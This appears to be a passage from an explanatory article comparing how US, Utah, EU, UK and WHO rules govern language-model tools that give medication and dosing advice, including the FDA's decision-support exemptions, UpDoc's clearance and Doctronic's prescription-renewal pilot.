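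A general-purpose chatbot may not have to meet these requirements because its maker claims no medical purpose. A patient could then get the same wrong dose from a regulated product and an unregulated one that differ only in their marketing. The maker's claim may be harder to defend if it invites users to connect their medical records.

The dose tool is the hardest to classify. If a clinician asks about cefepime for a patient with poor kidney function, the tool might show the reduced dose and the supporting passage from the approved labelling. The FDA's examples of exempt software include software that makes recommendations consistent with a drug's labelling. But if the patient then starts continuous dialysis, pharmacists may consider several doses reasonable, and a tool that gives only one has a weaker claim to be exempt.

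The FDA also assumes that a clinician with little time will not check the basis for a recommendation, so software for urgent decisions cannot meet the last condition. The guidance has two examples involving digoxin, a heart drug that is toxic if the dose is even slightly too high. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin is exempt. Software that assesses whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device, because the decision is urgent and the software gives a specific instruction.

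A doctor could ask a clinical chatbot both of those digoxin questions within a minute. Older decision-support software had separate functions that a regulator could examine one by one, but a free-text product has no boundaries between functions unless its developer builds them.

Renewal software does not qualify for the exemption because it replaces the professional's decision instead of informing it. Who regulates the product is still unsettled, since states decide who may prescribe and federal law defines what a device is. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

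Software that only checks orders has the clearest route to exemption. The guidance lists warnings about drug interactions, allergies and duplicate prescriptions as exempt if the clinician can review their basis, but a sepsis alarm is a device. So a company could put a language model into hospitals to look for drug interactions without showing the FDA any results beforehand. The models that Blotske and colleagues tested often failed at this task.

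### What a maker has to show

Makers of exempt software do not need FDA approval, but the agency recommends that they give clinicians information including the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, a plain description of how it works, and the results of any clinical studies that validated it. The agency also recommends that the software alert clinicians to missing or unexpected patient data.

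A maker that followed this advice would disclose much of what a hospital needs to judge a medication tool. However, the FDA sets no minimum score, so a score as low as GPT-5-chat's on the potassium cases would not by itself make the tool a device. Makers may also use other methods to let clinicians review the basis for a tool's recommendations.

A language model may not meet the condition that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that ranks treatments for depression by their results in clinical studies. The FDA counts it as a device because the clinician cannot read the full study reports or see which studies best matched the patient. A model that recommends an antidepressant from what it learned in training has the same problem. It can write a convincing explanation afterwards, but the explanation may not reflect how it chose the drug.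 Citations help only if the cited studies support the recommendation.

The evidence the FDA asks for when software counts as a device depends on the software's risk and on whether a similar product is already on sale. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices keep test data separate from training data, report results for different groups of patients, and plan how to monitor the device in use. The draft covers every kind of AI device, from scan readers to dose calculators, and contains no test specific to medication recommendations.

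In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that guides people with type 2 diabetes through changes to their insulin dose. The company describes it as the first cleared medical software to use language models that talk to patients, according to the law firm Steptoe.

A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. A fixed algorithm then calculates each dose from the patient's readings. The language model handles the conversation and does not choose the dose.

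The FDA cleared the app because it was similar enough to an existing insulin product, d-Nav. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable." The company instead submitted software tests, a risk analysis and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The agreed plan for later changes requires the app to pass every test and keep its fixed dosing rules.

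Calculating the dose with a fixed algorithm is a sensible way to avoid many of the errors found in tests of language models, such as confusing two forms of insulin because their names often appear together in text. But a mistake in the conversation can still lead to the wrong dose. If a patient says "one hundred and eighteen" and the app records 180, the algorithm will calculate a dose for the wrong blood sugar. The FDA's summary gives no error rate for spoken entries.

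MedTech Dive has reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, which seems to contradict UpDoc's claim. Both descriptions may be defensible, since the FDA refers to a "Conversation Service" in its summary and never mentions a language model. Either way, the clearance gives little indication of how the agency would judge a model that picked the dose itself.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

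The FDA has been asking for advice since 2024 on how to oversee generative AI devices before and after they go on sale. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that can recommend evidence but not require it, met that November to discuss this. In its background paper for the meeting, the FDA acknowledged open questions about how to regulate these products.

In September 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Mondaq reports that the questions covered how to detect and respond to changes in performance, and that the request set no new expectations for companies.

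The FDA published the most detailed plan so far in August 2026, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions. The paper compares the testing of AI devices with the training and examination of clinicians. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed summary, lists ten areas that a benchmark might cover. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

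Two of the ten areas include medication tasks. Clinical knowledge tests would cover contraindications, interactions and patients with special needs. Calculation tests would cover unit conversions and doses based on weight or kidney function. Other areas match weaknesses that models have shown in medication tests, such as false confidence, failure to ask for missing facts, and different answers to a repeated or reworded question. A benchmark with enough drug cases in these areas would be close to what the pharmacists want.

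The FDA also suggests that the people who judge the answers be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. The same would apply if another language model did the judging. CSEDB would not meet this standard because DeepSeek-R1 graded its own answers.

After the benchmark, a company might have to confirm the results in one of five ways:

1. Run the device on past patients' data.
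2. Run it alongside real care without showing its answers to the clinicians.
3. Have actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its answers to real cases.
5. Follow patients in a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial.

The test of gpt-oss-120b on NHS records was of the first kind, and the Kenyan trial was of the last. The FDA would ask for more evidence the more independently a device acts and the more harm a wrong answer could do, but it would not ask for a trial of every device. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin would need a high level of evidence even though the patient makes the final decision, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower that level. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision would need less evidence than starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke without supervision.

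Under this scheme, a list of drugs for automatic renewal should not get a single risk rating. Renewing a blood thinner might take the same few clicks as renewing a mild skin cream, but renewing the blood thinner by mistake could kill the patient.

None of this is a requirement. The FDA states on the web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not even draft guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect from companies. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

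### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The most disputed idea in the discussion paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the company monitored it closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version of a model and one group of patients, while monitoring continues when the model or its patients change. It also argues that the cost of such a study can bankrupt a small company.

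Monitoring would catch some problems that no earlier test could. For example, a company that reran its medication benchmark every night would soon notice if a supplier changed the underlying model and the new version gave worse doses. But the nightly test can find only the kinds of errors that its cases cover.

Having clinicians review a sample of real answers would help with the rest, though slowly if the errors are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and clinicians review 200 answers a month. The chance that the month's sample contains a dangerous answer is:

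1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%

After a year and 2,400 reviewed answers, the chance of finding the problem rises to 91%. If the product gives 20,000 answers a month, it will have given about 240 dangerous answers by then. Reviewers would find the problem sooner with a larger sample or one that concentrates on risky drugs. This is a reason to test before sale as well as monitor, since 3,000 realistic benchmark cases could reveal the same error rate before any patient was at risk.

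Lenz, a regulatory specialist at a law firm, notes the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

The FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The comments gave competing advice, and the agency has not yet said which ideas it will adopt.

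### Disclosure rules for hospital software

Another US agency, the federal health IT office, has come closer to requiring companies to publish test results. It certifies electronic patient record systems, and most hospitals need a certified system for some federal payment schemes. Since January 2025, certified systems that supply predictive decision support have had to show users 31 facts about each tool. The definition of predictive decision support is broad enough to include a language model that recommends a treatment.

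The facts include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, who paid for its development, the data behind it, measures of its accuracy and fairness, any test on outside data, and the schedule for updates. People in the field often call this list a model card, and some compare it to a nutrition label.

These duties are binding on companies that hold certificates, but they require only disclosure and do not require a tool to perform well. A company that has not tested its tool on outside data can mark that information as unavailable. The duties also do not cover a chatbot that a patient uses at home, or a separate product that a doctor uses on a phone.

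In December 2025, the office proposed removing the model card requirements as part of a large cut to its certification rules, arguing that this would reduce the burden on developers. Hospitals could still demand the same information in their contracts, but a small hospital has little power over a large supplier. Filling in a model card's 31 fields costs far less than running a trial, so repeal would save companies relatively little and make it harder for hospitals to find out whether anyone had tested a tool on other hospitals' patients.

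### Utah's renewal programme

Utah instead waived some of its own rules for Doctronic and monitored the results, an arrangement it calls a regulatory sandbox. The 12-month agreement began in January 2026. The state relies on the staged review by doctors and did not require a public medication benchmark before launch.

Results from the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah came out in May. TechTarget reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew.

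At those rates, 1,000 cases would produce 720 recommendations to renew, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. Without a physician's review, those 65 renewals would go to the pharmacy. Some would probably be harmless, for example if the physician only wanted a shorter supply, but others could be dangerous. A count of disagreements by reason and severity would therefore be more useful than the percentage.

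The 91% is below Doctronic's public figure of 97%. In January, Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figures may describe different tasks, such as choosing a treatment for a new complaint and deciding whether to renew a drug. The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

Critics object to how the programme works and to who supervises it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that its oversight board has five AI specialists and no doctors. John Whyte of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever software makes clinical decisions without proper physician oversight. Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's commerce department, replied that the state designed the waivers to test new AI tools safely.

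One of the main technical objections to Utah's pilot is that the software may not have access to the patient's full record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the pilot should require access to the record from the patient's usual doctor. It weighed the advantages of this access against the information that US clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription.

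That is a fair comparison, because a doctor on a video call may not have the full record either. But a doctor who is unsure can refuse or ask for a blood test, and the software has to detect when it should do the same. The comparison would also be stronger with an error rate for ordinary renewals. If doctors working from limited records make as many mistakes as Doctronic's system, the lack of a record is a reason to improve both.

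### The European Union, the United Kingdom and the World Health Organization

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software with a medical purpose is a device, and there is no general exemption for software that shows clinicians the basis for its recommendations. Software that informs treatment decisions falls in class IIa or higher, where IIa is the second-lowest of four risk classes. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an outside body must assess the product before sale, and the maker must supply clinical evidence.

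The dose tool that might be exempt in the US would therefore usually need an outside assessment in the EU. A chatbot sold to advise patients on their drugs would need one too. But as in the US, whether the law applies depends on the maker's intended purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot can fall outside it.

The EU's AI Act also requires makers of medical devices that need an outside assessment to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show suitable accuracy. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2, 2028. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed taking medical devices out of the part of the Act where these duties apply directly. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, such as documenting their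 models, but these do not include testing medical advice.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also judges software by its intended purpose. It has said that a general language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model adapted or marketed for medical use probably is one. The British rules are based on older European law that puts much software in the lowest risk class, where makers can certify their own products.

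Companies that supply software to the National Health Service in England must also follow a clinical safety standard, which requires them to list the ways their product could harm patients and show how they have reduced each risk. A wrong dose belongs on that list, but the standard sets no acceptable error rate for doses. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a program where it works with selected companies to learn how to test new products. A national commission set up in 2025 is advising the MHRA on new rules.

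The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance in 2024 on large multimodal models, which can handle images and other data as well as text. The WHO recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve such models for health care. It also recommends independent audits after release, with published results for different groups of users. The WHO cannot enforce these recommendations, but countries without a large regulator may use them when writing their own rules.

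| | Binding duties | Guidance | Proposals and appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Device law; disclosure rules for certified record systems | Decision support guidance; draft guidance on AI devices | FDA discussion paper; the officials' article in *JAMA* |
| Utah | Terms of the agreement with Doctronic | State policy memorandum | None comparable |
| EU | Medical Device Regulation; AI Act, with duties for devices still to come | Official advice on classifying software | Proposals to delay and simplify the rules |
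| UK | Medical device regulations; NHS safety standard in England | MHRA advice on software and AI | Work of the national commission |
| WHO | None | Guidance on large multimodal models | Its recommendations to governments |

None of these requires a language model to pass a medication-specific benchmark. The FDA's discussion paper comes closest, because it lists drug interactions and dosing based on kidney function as things to test. The hospital order-entry test is more specific, but a private organization runs it, and it tests a hospital's system and does not license products.

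### Too few rules or too many

Critics argue that the current rules leave most chatbots untested by anyone other than their makers, and for general-purpose products this is largely correct. The FDA has authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, according to Steptoe, but the chatbots that patients are most likely to ask about their medicines do not need authorization, which matters most for patients who ask at home.

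The gap is smaller for clinicians' tools, because a professional makes the decision and the FDA asks for enough information to check the advice. But clinicians may accept wrong advice without checking it, which weakens that protection. The FDA warns about this automation bias in its guidance, yet it lets makers decide initially whether their own products are exempt.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports matching evidence to risk. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it warns that badly designed rules, whether too lax or too strict, could delay useful tools, discourage investment and help foreign competitors. AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argued before the 2026 revision that changes in FDA policy had made the future of medical AI less certain.

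The 2022 guidance shows that strict rules can make a tool worse. Adding unsuitable alternatives to a correct dose does not protect a patient, and it could lead a hurried doctor to pick the wrong one. Delay can also harm patients, particularly in clinics with few doctors or pharmacists. But device regulation does not always require an expensive trial, since UpDoc reached the market without a clinical study. UpDoc used a fixed dosing rule, and a similar product was already on sale, advantages that a model choosing drugs by itself would lack.

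The two criticisms conflict less if a rule requires companies to publish test results instead of getting prior approval. The FDA already recommends that makers of exempt tools describe their validation studies to clinicians. It could ask makers of tools that give drug advice to also report results on an independent medication benchmark, counting missed dangers and false alarms separately. A small company could afford this much more easily than a trial if someone else maintained the benchmark. Hospitals could then reject a poor tool without waiting for the FDA to ban it, but patients would gain less, because few people check a chatbot's test results before asking it about a dose.
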